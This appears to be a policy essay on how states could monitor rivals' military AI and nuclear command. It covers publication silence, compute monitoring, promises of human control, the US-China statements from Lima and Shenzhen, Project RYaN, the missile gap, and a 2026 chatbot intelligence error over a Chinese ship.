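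David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) recounts that Flyorov found no response in the American journals and no other articles on nuclear fission. The names of the leading nuclear physicists had vanished too, so they had not simply switched to other subjects. He concluded that the Americans were secretly working on an atomic bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

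Flyorov was right about the bomb, but the silence began before the project he inferred from it. American physicists started voluntarily withholding papers on fission in 1940, mainly to keep the results from Germany, more than a year before their government committed to building a weapon. Anyone who had drawn Flyorov's conclusion in the summer of 1940 would have been premature, because the silence then showed only that scientists thought the subject was dangerous.

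Stalin's government also had better evidence, because Soviet spies had obtained details of the British bomb project in the autumn of 1941. Historians disagree about how much difference Flyorov's letter made. He had to rule out other reasons for the absence of published research, while stolen documents could describe the work directly.

He had good reasons to rule them out. Papers on fission had stopped across the whole field and at many universities at once, and so had papers by the scientists who studied it. Fission also had almost no commercial value at the time, so few scientists had a business reason to hide their results.

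### When a laboratory goes quiet today

An AI laboratory that stops publishing may be doing secret military work, guarding trade secrets or losing staff. Trade secrets are the most common reason. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld the kind of detail it had given about GPT-3, citing competition and safety. A foreign analyst who, like Flyorov, took silence as a sign of weapons research might have inferred a secret weapons programme, but a valuable product was enough to explain the change. OpenAI later worked with the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so commercial secrecy does not rule out military work.

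Further evidence can help to separate the explanations.

| Where to look | Secret military work | Trade secrets | Loss of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missing authors | Absent from all public work but still employed | Visible at product launches and trade events | Publishing from a new employer |
| The missing topics | Those with military uses, at several institutions | Those that improve the company's products | Nearly all of them |
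| Products | None that would explain the missing research | New versions keep appearing | Releases slow down or stop |
| Recruitment | Security vetting, limits on nationality | High pay, strict confidentiality terms | Repeated advertisements for the same posts |
| Income | Defence contracts, or money with no clear source | Sales and private investors | Shrinking budgets |

Following the authors is the most useful of these checks and the closest to what Flyorov did. Suppose a laboratory stops publishing, and an analyst starts with a 70 per cent chance that it is protecting trade secrets, 20 per cent that it has lost staff and 10 per cent that it is doing military work. She then finds that the main authors have disappeared from public life. This might happen in 10 per cent of trade-secret cases, 5 per cent of lost-staff cases and 60 per cent of military cases, though these figures are invented.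 Multiplying each starting chance by its figure gives 7 for trade secrets, 1 for lost staff and 6 for military work, a total of 14. The chance of military work rises from 10 to 43 per cent, but trade secrets remain slightly more likely, at 50 per cent.

A pattern across institutions would be more convincing. If several universities stopped publishing on, say, detecting submarines by sonar but continued to publish on everything else, a commercial reason would be hard to find, because universities have fewer trade secrets than companies. The analyst should first check that the papers have really stopped, since work that seems to have disappeared may still be available to readers in China. In 2023 CNKI, China's main academic database, cut off many foreign subscribers from parts of its collection.

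A government that knows the Flyorov story can also easily avoid silence by having its scientists keep publishing harmless papers under their own names while they do other work. Steady publication from a laboratory is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### Chips and data centres

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. The data centres that house them are large, give off a lot of heat and use a lot of electricity. IFP describes computing power as a crucial and observable input to AI development, and wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring it without the help of the country being monitored. Four kinds of evidence are available for this.

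| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Size, building progress, cooling equipment | The type of chip, and who uses it |
| Power supply | An upper limit on the number of chips | Whether the site runs at full capacity |
| Trade data | Shipments of chips and servers to a country | Chips made at home, resale, false labels |
| Purchase records | The buyer and the model of chip | Secret purchases and front companies |

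Power is the best single measure of a data centre's size. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of large data centres partly by examining their cooling equipment in satellite images, because nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat. An Nvidia H100, a chip common in large data centres since 2023, needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling. A 100-megawatt site could therefore run about 71,000 of them.

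The calculation depends on knowing which chips the site uses. Chips that do a third of the work for the same electricity would give it a third of the computing power, but the roof would look the same. Purchase records or a photograph from inside would identify the chips. An observer can also get some advance notice by watching the substation and power lines, which usually have to be in place before the chips are switched on.

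None of this shows what the chips are used for. A data centre that trains a model to plan air strikes may look just like one that answers students' questions. Location and ownership are better clues. A new data centre inside a missile force's headquarters, with its own power supply and guards, would be much stronger evidence of military use than one ten times larger outside a commercial city.

### What rental and smuggling hide

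A Chinese company can rent computing power in another country and use it over the internet. The chips never enter China, so they do not appear in images of Chinese data centres or in Chinese import records. Analysts who count only hardware in China will underestimate what Chinese companies can train.

An American rule meant to close this route took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires licences for advanced AI chips used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Licence applications could give American officials a record of who rents what. But the rule could also drive customers to intermediaries, or to data centres with chips it does not cover. A fall in known rentals would then partly reflect better concealment.

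The rule will also make silence harder to interpret. Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost such access entirely. If Moonshot publishes nothing for much of 2027, a chip shortage will be an obvious explanation.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. One way to look for smuggling is to compare a country's chip imports with the power available to its data centres. If a country imports 50,000 chips but its data centres have power for only 20,000, the other 30,000 may be in storage or may have gone to another country.

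Rented chips probably matter more to China's general progress than to direct military use, because an army would be reluctant to run secret programs on foreign-owned machines. But a company can train a model abroad and bring it home as a file, and running the finished model takes far less equipment than training it. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, needs about a terabyte of memory at one byte each, which a single server with eight advanced chips can hold. A headquarters could install a few such servers in an ordinary room, where they would not show up in satellite images.

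### How far behind are Chinese models?

Published models show directly what a country's laboratories can do. China's best models are mostly open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters and run them. The best American models are closed, and users can reach them only through the company's service.

Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models in months, by finding how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's score on a set of tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used this method to put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) had found a larger gap for skills such as breaking into computer systems.

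The estimates differ partly because they measure different abilities, some of which matter more than others for monitoring military AI. Estimates of a three-month lag in general knowledge and a six-month lag in cyber attacks may both be accurate. Developers can also raise a model's score through distillation, which means training it on the answers of a stronger model. IFP urges the American government to help companies stop rivals from distilling their models. To the extent that a Chinese model's score comes from distillation, it reflects access to American models rather than independent skill.

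The gap may not matter much for military purposes, because a model three months behind the best is still better than anything that existed a year ago, and armed forces take far longer than three months to adopt new software. Any army can download such a model, even if its country has no leading laboratory, so a nation's own models are a poor guide to what its soldiers can use.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

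Public tests cover only models that companies have released. A laboratory may finish a model months before releasing it, use it privately in the meantime, or never release it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that American companies hold their models back for five months on average and Chinese companies for one. A three-month American lead in released models would then be a seven-month lead in the models the laboratories actually have. If Chinese companies held their models back longer than American ones, the real lead could be zero, or the Chinese companies could be ahead.

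Public tests can miss much of an AI company's progress, as Anthropic's case shows. As of August 2026, Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent speed-up in AI progress, according to IFP, although Anthropic's own tests showed faster progress with its new Mythos models. The evaluator METR then got access to Anthropic's internal data and estimated, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI that helped with the research.

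These findings cover different months and different evidence, so they do not strictly conflict. But anyone relying on the public tests in August would have had little reason to expect METR's result. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers outside the company therefore have to take much on trust.

A foreign intelligence service would have no such invitation. Sarma and colleagues consider the use of AI to speed up AI research the most relevant early sign of a sudden jump in ability. They think outsiders inferring it from indirect signals would be far less reliable than the laboratories themselves. A service could still watch for such signals, such as a company hiring fewer junior programmers while releasing more software, or devoting a growing share of its chips to its own research. Each has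 ordinary explanations, such as a hiring freeze or a loss of customers.

The same gap in monitoring applies to models made for an army. A company could train a special version of its public model on military data and hand it over without announcing it. The public version would show roughly how capable the underlying system was, but not what the company had added or which safeguards it had removed.

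### From national capacity to military use

A country's AI capacity is very weak evidence that it is putting AI to a dangerous military use, because nearly all of that capacity is civilian. Suppose that a major power has a 95 per cent chance of showing strong AI capacity if it is automating nuclear launch, and an 80 per cent chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so observing strong capacity would raise a starting estimate of 2 per cent that the country is automating launch to 2.4 per cent, which is too small a rise to justify any government changing its policy.

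A lack of capacity can be more informative, but only for some thresholds. A country with few chips and specialists would struggle to hunt for mobile launchers across a continent. It could still automate a launch, because a system like Perimeter needs neither.

National figures become useful when they lead analysts to a particular institution, because a national rise in AI talent alone gives them nothing so specific to investigate. If a specialist in combining sensor data moves from a commercial laboratory to a missile research institute, and the institute then buys servers and stops publishing on early warning, each event could have an innocent explanation, but those explanations are less convincing when the events occur together.

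## Can promises of human control be checked?

Several governments have promised that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. The wording of a promise shows what a government was willing to rule out, and a change in wording may mean that the government has become less willing to do so. A promise does not show how a command system works.

### Promises made since 2022

In its defence AI strategy of June 2022, Britain promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, regardless of how it used AI. A month later, in a joint paper to the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, Britain, France and the United States promised "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use.

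The US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 promised that a human would stay "in the loop" wherever an action was critical to "informing and executing" a decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. This promise is broad, since "informing" seems to cover warning and advice, and "executing" covers sending the order and firing. But a posture review is only the policy of one administration. Saalman noted in February 2026 that the Trump administration had not published its own review, which leaves the status of the 2022 wording unclear.

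China joined in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* calls this the first such agreement between the two countries, after months in which China had reportedly resisted any nuclear arms talks. The agreement was a political statement and included no way to check compliance.

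In the defence act for fiscal year 2025, the US Congress called for "positive human actions", but only as a statement of policy with no penalty attached. A stricter bill, introduced in 2023, would have banned the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that is not under meaningful human control, but it did not pass in that Congress.

In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command, which called for human control and oversight. Nearly 120 states voted for it, fewer than ten voted against and more than 40 abstained. The United States voted against it, although it had already promised much the same thing. A vote against a resolution is weak evidence that a state rejects the principle, since the state may object to another clause or to the forum.

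The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding, but it has no rule about who or what may fire a nuclear weapon. Its review conferences, including the one in spring 2026, work by consensus and can adopt political commitments without amending the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea has announced its withdrawal.

### The incident channel of September 2026

After Xi visited Washington in September 2026, China and the United States said they would set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. The Chinese statement was one page long and gave few details.

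Early in October, Kevin Rudd, president of the Asia Society, told Chinese state television that he understood the channel was already running. The programme, CCTV's *A US-China AI "Turning Point"?* (2026), compared the channel to the Moscow-Washington hotline, set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis.

The White House and Beijing described one minor outcome of this summit differently, which is a useful guide to reading accounts of the next one. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", which the Trump administration prefers to "artificial intelligence". When asked about this, the Chinese foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

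### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI [super intelligence] makes". He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". His remarks appear in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

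The official Chinese account, from the state news agency Xinhua, contains no such agreement. In it, Xi says that the two countries should communicate more, guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This one sentence does not mention weapons or military decisions. It appears among Xi's own remarks, at the end of a long paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade and drugs. The points that both sides accepted come later, and the main one is to draw up an action plan for stable relations.

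| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave it | The treasury secretary, in an interview | The state news agency, in writing |
| Presented as | An agreement between the leaders | A remark by Xi |
| What it covers | "Any military decisions", or only "major" actions | AI in general |
| The human's role | To be "involved" | To keep control |
| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

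The two accounts are compatible. Xi may have agreed to more than Xinhua reported, and he would be unlikely to object to the principle. But the American account is poor evidence of a Chinese commitment, because it comes from a minister with no responsibility for the armed forces, and the White House had already overstated an agreement in September. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

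Bessent's wording is also imprecise. "Any military decisions" would include choosing a supply route, while "major military actions" might leave out a strike on a single ship. A person can be "involved" by switching a system on a week before it fires. The Lima statement was narrower but more precise, and the two governments described it in nearly the same words.

### "Relevant weapon systems"

A year after Lima, on 27 November 2025, China published a white paper on arms control. It says that in military uses of AI, "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control. Saalman points out that this is a return to older language. China had used almost the same phrase in a paper for the United Nations in December 2021, and had added that people should be able to suspend such systems at any time. China did not specify in either document which systems were relevant.

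One reading is that China has changed its policy and wants more freedom to automate. Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls the white paper the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, so an accidental omission is unlikely. The official English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also describes older nuclear declarations in detail, including a June 1998 promise by China and the United States not to target their nuclear weapons at each other, but the Lima statement is not among them. China's possible move to launch on warning could also give it a reason to want faster decisions.

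The other reading is that Chinese officials reuse approved phrases. Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda* treats the passage on AI as a restatement of China's existing position, and quotes the Chinese formula that AI must always remain under human control. Xi's sentence in Shenzhen a year later was almost identical. The nuclear passages of the 2019 defence white paper also largely repeated those of 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *New Chinese White Paper Subtly Criticizes Trump's Approach to Arms Control*. Chinese experts had been expecting the 2025 paper for more than a year, so officials may have drafted parts of it before Lima.

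China's behaviour elsewhere fits this second reading better. In September 2024 it declined to endorse a declaration from REAIM, a series of summits on military AI, in which 63 countries stressed human control over nuclear weapons use. Two months later Xi accepted that principle in Lima, so which documents China supports seems to depend partly on who wrote them. In October 2026, almost a year after the white paper, the state broadcaster CCTV was still describing the Lima commitment in its original, explicitly nuclear terms, which the government probably would not have allowed if it wanted to abandon the promise.

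China more likely left out the nuclear wording from drafting habit than because it was preparing to automate launch. Suppose the probability of leaving it out was 0.8 if China was preparing to automate launch and 0.6 if it was not. The likelihood ratio is 1.3, which would raise a starting estimate of 2 per cent that China was preparing to do so to about 2.6 per cent. Both probabilities are guesses, but the second has to be fairly high because China had used the broader phrase before. It would be more worrying if Chinese officials refused to repeat the Lima sentence when directly asked, or if references to it disappeared from official websites.

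### What each promise would forbid

Three imaginary systems show the practical effect of the wording. In the first, AI alone judges whether an attack is under way, and the leader then decides. The second launches nuclear weapons by fixed rules, with no AI and no human decision, as Perimeter would have done in its fully automatic mode. The third uses AI to start a large conventional strike by itself.

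| Would the system break the promise? | AI alone assesses the attack | Fixed rules launch nuclear weapons | AI starts a conventional strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| US posture review, 2022 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lima, 2024 | Probably not | Yes | No |
| Chinese white paper, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, if the weapons are "relevant" |
| Shenzhen, American account | Unclear | Not clearly | Yes |
| Shenzhen, Chinese account | Unclear | Not clearly | Probably |

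The Lima statement covers only the decision itself, so a president who had four minutes to accept a machine's assessment would still comply with it. But it applies to any technology, whereas the later wording concerns AI, and a government could argue that a simple automatic system isn't AI. The Lima statement is still the most useful statement China has agreed to for the most serious threshold.

### Why software is hard to inspect

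To confirm that a state is keeping such a promise, an inspector would have to establish four things:

1. The command software contains no route from a sensor to a launch that bypasses people.
2. It is the software that the command posts actually run.
3. Nobody changes it after the inspector leaves.
4. There is no second system somewhere else.

One way to check such a promise is to read the command system's code, but no nuclear state could safely allow this. Code that recognises an attack would also show an enemy how to hide or fake one. A flaw in the part that authenticates orders might let an enemy block them. A state with few weapons would have most to fear, because its ability to retaliate could depend on keeping that flaw secret. Even an honest government would therefore refuse, so a refusal is almost no evidence that a state is hiding automated launch.

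The third condition is even harder to meet. American and Russian inspectors used to count the warheads on each other's missiles, and a state that wanted to cheat afterwards had to move heavy objects that satellites might see. But a state can replace a program in minutes without moving anything. The 1998 promise on targeting had the same weakness, since a crew could reload the old targets without any outsider knowing.

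Political demand for strict checks is also low. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen meeting (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). China argues in its white paper that nuclear-armed states differ so much that "no measures to reduce nuclear risks" can apply to all of them. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) takes this as a sign that Beijing is still reluctant to accept the managed deterrence that arms control involves.

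### Partial remedies

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements have to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. Six kinds of measure could help, though none meets all four conditions.

Governments could begin by exchanging written definitions of human control. Each would state which steps need a person, who that person is and what that person must be able to do. Saalman found China's meaning of "human control" unclear. It is also uncertain whether the stricter American standard for nuclear weapons covers systems that can carry both nuclear and conventional weapons. An exchange could reveal that one side counts switching a system on beforehand as control. It would not expose a lie, but precise definitions would make a lie easier to disprove later.

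A state could also demonstrate its procedures by letting foreign officers watch a launch drill. A modest precedent dates from around New Year 2000, when governments feared that the change of date would confuse computers. Russian officers sat beside Americans at a base in Colorado and watched shared missile-warning data. Visitors to a drill could see whether crews check an order, how long they have and whether a refusal stops the launch. They would not see a second mode that the state switches on only in a crisis. For example, Soviet officers could have staged a truthful drill of their normal procedures without revealing that Perimeter existed.

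In a fail-safe review, a state examines its own nuclear systems for ways they could cause a mistaken, accidental or unauthorised launch. The United States carried one out in the early 1990s, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for fiscal year 2022. Reviewers with full access could find faults the government does not know about, such as a network that cuts officers out when it reroutes messages, or a support tool that has gradually gained authority. A fail-safe review is the only measure that lets someone read the code without showing it to an enemy. It cannot reassure a rival about deliberate automation, because outsiders learn only what the government publishes. But it reduces the danger even if nobody else believes the results, and a state can do it without waiting for an agreement.

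Washington and Beijing have chosen incident notification as their remedy. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1971 to tell each other at once if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. A similar rule for AI might cover a false alarm that had put forces on alert.

CCTV, citing CNN, recounts a case that shows how hard it would be to define an AI incident. An intelligence analyst's chatbot misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and a report went out that the ship was carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board it when an officer checked the report and found that AI had helped to write it. Neither government has published a definition that would settle whether this counts as an AI incident. A state is most likely to report events that its rival has already noticed, so the channel would miss most faults that stayed inside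 a command post. The channel also works only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon.

Facility inspections would be a much larger step, though China already accepts many in other fields. By the end of 2024 it had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, according to its white paper, and it supports an internationally verifiable ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. Inspectors in a command post could count seats, consoles and launch keys, and notice if crews were gone. Without reading any code, they might also test a switch that someone has to close by hand before an order can leave the building. But they would miss software changes, cables they were not shown and posts whose locations are secret. Inspections would also make a nuclear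 bunker easier to destroy in a war, which is not true of a chemical plant.

Technical checks on computing are meant to work despite secrecy. A computer can turn a program into a short fingerprint, called a hash, which changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A state could give its rival the hash of its approved command software, and a tamper-resistant chip in the command computer could later report the hash of whatever was running. A match would show that the program had not changed, without revealing its contents.

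This would meet the third condition for that one computer if both sides trusted the chip. It would not show that the original program was safe. It could also miss a change to separate settings, such as the number of explosions that triggers a launch, and it would reveal nothing about a second computer. Broader checks, such as monitoring large data centres, could detect the training of a powerful model but would probably miss an automated launch system, because it needs so little computing power.

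A realistic combination would start with definitions, then add national fail-safe reviews with published summaries, and notification of false alarms. These measures would mainly reduce accidents and misunderstandings. A government determined to automate in secret could evade all of them.

### Is an unverifiable promise worth having?

The case against such promises is that dishonest states make them as readily as honest ones. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. A promise may also do harm if it persuades other governments to stop checking for violations.

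The arithmetic partly supports this view. Suppose that 95 per cent of states that keep people in control would make the promise, as would 90 per cent of states with automated launch. If the estimated chance that a state has automated launch were 2 per cent, its promise would lower that estimate to 1.9 per cent. A refusal would be more informative, raising the estimate to about 4 per cent, because states with automated launch would be twice as likely to refuse. These figures are invented, but the pattern should hold wherever states can make the promise with little effort or risk.

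The argument for promises is that they help after a suspected violation, as the same convention shows. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Because the Soviet Union had promised not to make biological weapons, the United States could formally ask it to explain the outbreak. Moscow blamed infected meat, and President Boris Yeltsin did not admit until 1992 that the military was responsible. The promise obliged the Soviet Union to explain the outbreak and gave others an explanation to investigate, though it did not prevent the weapons programme or bring a quick confession.

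A promise about nuclear launch could work the same way. If a state disbanded its launch crews, the promise would give other governments grounds to ask privately which person now approves an order, a question the state could otherwise dismiss as its own business. An evasive or false answer would be further evidence. Promises also matter inside a government. An American officer or contractor told to build an automatic launch system can point to the defence act, as can a member of Congress. This effect is probably much weaker in China, where neither the press nor a legislature could expose a breach.

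A promise of human control has some value, contrary to what the sceptics say, if it is specific enough to break. They are right that it should barely change an estimate on the day a government makes it. The Lima statement is specific enough, because a launch that no human decided on would plainly violate it. Bessent's account of Shenzhen mostly isn't, since almost any system has a human "involved" somewhere. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. A written sentence from both governments repeating the Lima wording would be more useful than a broader promise that only one of them has described.

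## How can monitoring mislead or do harm?

Because a government can't fully check a rival's promise of human control, its intelligence services will keep looking for signs that the rival has broken it. This search can make war more likely, because analysts may find a threat that does not exist and the rival may mistake their spying for preparations to attack. The best-documented case is Project RYaN, the Soviet search for signs of a Western nuclear attack in the 1980s.

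### Project RYaN

RYaN is an abbreviation of the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence service, explained the project's purpose to his officers in secret speeches in March and May 1981. He told them "not to miss the real risk of the outbreak of war", according to texts from Ukrainian archives published by the National Security Archive (2018). Soviet leaders feared a strike aimed at killing them. By January 1983 Andropov led the country, and he told a West German politician that the Pershing II missiles due in Europe that year could arrive in about six minutes. Some Soviet plans involved striking first if an attack seemed certain, so a false warning could have been catastrophic.

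In February 1983, KGB headquarters ordered its stations in foreign capitals to find out where Western leaders would shelter, how much blood was in blood banks and what church leaders were doing. Officers also had to watch the institutions that would run a nuclear war and report on them at least every two weeks. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, later published the orders. A former Soviet chief of staff called his accounts falsifications, but East German files and KGB annual reports released by the National Security Archive support their main points.

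The table gives examples from the KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984), with possible innocent explanations and a judgement of how diagnostic each indicator is. The full list had 292 indicators, covering politics, the armed forces, intelligence services, civil defence and the economy.

| What KGB officers looked for | Innocent explanation | Diagnosticity |
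|---|---|---|
| Many official cars parked at the White House | A budget dispute | Weak |
| Officials suddenly leaving receptions at the same time | A domestic emergency | Weak |
| Former presidents arriving in Washington | A state funeral | Weak |
| The president and his family leaving for a nuclear shelter | An exercise, or a threat to his life | Moderate |
| Nuclear bombs moved from storage to aircraft not normally on alert | A large exercise, or a reaction to Soviet moves | Moderate to strong |

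*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, analyses the East German files on Project RYaN. Jones thinks the complete list of indicators makes RYaN look more rational than Gordievsky's shorter version did. For example, the KGB had identified two aircraft from which a president could direct a nuclear war. Fischer is more critical. Some indicators, such as the mass slaughter of cattle, reflected how the Soviet Union and its allies would themselves prepare for war. But a third of American strategic nuclear forces were always on alert, so an attack might not have needed long preparations.

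American analysts had noticed the same difficulty twenty years earlier. The *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–61, April 61* (1961) predicted that reliable military indicators would become fewer and less accessible as missiles grew more important. The KGB responded by watching more things, many of which had little to do with a decision to attack.

### The computer model

Gordievsky also described a large computer model at the Soviet defence ministry. It assigned numbers and weights to military, economic and psychological factors to calculate the "correlation of forces", the Soviet term for the overall balance of power. According to a 1990 review for the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the model put Soviet power at 45 per cent of American power in 1984. Below 40 per cent, the Soviet Union would count as dangerously inferior.

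A low score meant the Soviet Union was falling behind, possibly because of its weak economy. It was not evidence that the United States had decided to attack. The model might have helped with long-term planning, but a warning system has to distinguish the week before an attack from an ordinary week.

Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief, doubted that the Soviet plans for computers would work. Fischer found references to software problems that the KGB apparently never solved. He also found no sign that the KGB had ranked or weighted its 292 indicators, and the files do not show how many would have been enough for a warning.

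### Why the reports could mislead

The KGB's RYaN program tested only one hypothesis, that the West was preparing a surprise attack. The February 1983 orders warned that an attack might come under cover of an exercise, so an exercise could count as evidence of an attack. NATO had designed its crisis-management procedures to detect a Soviet attack in time to defend itself, but the KGB decided that they could also be used to prepare an attack, so they could count as evidence too. Erich Mielke, the East German security minister, repeatedly asked the KGB to consider other routes to war, such as a crisis in central Europe, but the Soviets ignored him.

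Officers also had to send alarming information even if they did not believe it. Gordievsky called the result a vicious circle, because the reports alarmed Moscow, which then demanded more. The requirement also made each alarming report weaker evidence of an attack. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an officer who reports only what he believes sends an alarming report in 60 per cent of weeks before an attack and 5 per cent of ordinary weeks, which gives a likelihood ratio of 12. If he has to report every alarming sign, the figures might rise to 90 and 60 per cent, which lowers the ratio to 1.5.

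It is unclear how often this happened. Vadim Bakatin, the last head of the KGB, remembered RYaN as "window dressing" that mostly produced reports that no attack was imminent. The later reports are indeed fairly calm. In September 1987, the KGB's *About Results of Intelligence Activities to Note Indicators* attributed increased NATO activity to discussions about removing missiles from Europe. Extraordinary meetings of the US National Security Council were among the listed signs of an attack, but a KGB report from May 1988 explained that some recent meetings had been about Panama.

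These reports show how hard it was to stop the project, which continued into 1989, after Washington and Moscow had agreed to destroy the missiles that had frightened Andropov. The reports date from a friendlier period than 1983, so they do not show what officers wrote that year.

### How close was war in 1983?

In 1983, the United States gave the Soviet Union real reasons to be nervous. American aircraft had been flying towards Soviet airspace and turning back at the last minute, a tactic "calculated to induce paranoia", according to a declassified American history. That spring, navy aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on a Pacific island. In September, Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed over their territory, and a few weeks later Petrov's satellite system gave its false alarm.

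Then, in November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed a nuclear war. They put on protective suits, moved to an alternate headquarters and used a new message format for releasing nuclear weapons. Several of these steps matched indicators in the KGB's later catalogue. Gordievsky wrote that on 8 or 9 November Moscow sent its residencies urgent telegrams about an alert that had not happened at American bases. One explanation Moscow suggested was that the countdown to a nuclear attack had begun.

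Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. The National Security Archive rejects the view that it was a "war scare that wasn't". Viktor Yesin, a Soviet missile officer at the time, said his forces and other nuclear forces went on combat alert during the exercise. British and American intelligence described the Soviet military reaction as unparalleled in scale and reported that it included moving nuclear weapons to the units that would deliver them.

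Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks he and others took Gordievsky's alarming cables too much at face value. In May 1983, the Soviet foreign minister told colleagues that the Americans would not dare to use nuclear missiles without enough reason. Andrian Danilevich, a senior military strategist, remembered frightening moments but no sense of an immediate threat in the General Staff. He thought the KGB might have exaggerated because it did not understand military matters. But Vitalii Kataev, an adviser on the defence industry, remembered the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period".

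Most of these recollections date from years later, but together they suggest that Soviet leaders were frightened without believing an attack was under way. Yesin said his side knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely rule out an attack. The Archive also acknowledges there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch.

RYaN probably contributed less to the danger in November 1983 than popular accounts suggest, because much of it did not yet exist. The KGB did not create the 300-post division to run it until July 1984, and East Germany did not start systematic collection until 1985. Schaefer and colleagues had no RYaN report from November 1983, so the system's effect on Soviet leaders that month is unknown. The larger system could have done more harm if another crisis had come in 1985.

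### The missile gap

American intelligence also greatly overestimated the Soviet missile threat. After the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in 1957, American analysts had few photographs of places where it might deploy more, so they relied heavily on estimates of what Soviet factories could produce.

In 1958, US intelligence agencies thought the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. In June 1961 they estimated that it had 50 to 100 launchers. By September they had lowered the estimate to between 10 and 25 because of new satellite photographs. Historians usually give the real number as four.

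John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In March 1961 he asked Congress to speed up American missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles on land and 41 missile submarines. The overestimate of Soviet missiles was only one cause, since the build-up continued after analysts had corrected it, but the political support it helped to create outlasted the correction. The Soviet Union then expanded its own forces, so the overestimate contributed to a real threat.

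### A false report about a Chinese ship

The chatbot error that CCTV recounted happened in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, and involved a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) broke the story for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, summarises the sequence, which CNN had from four unnamed people:

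1. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest, its list of cargo.
2. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo as nuclear weapon components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.
4. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
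5. Officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence, found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

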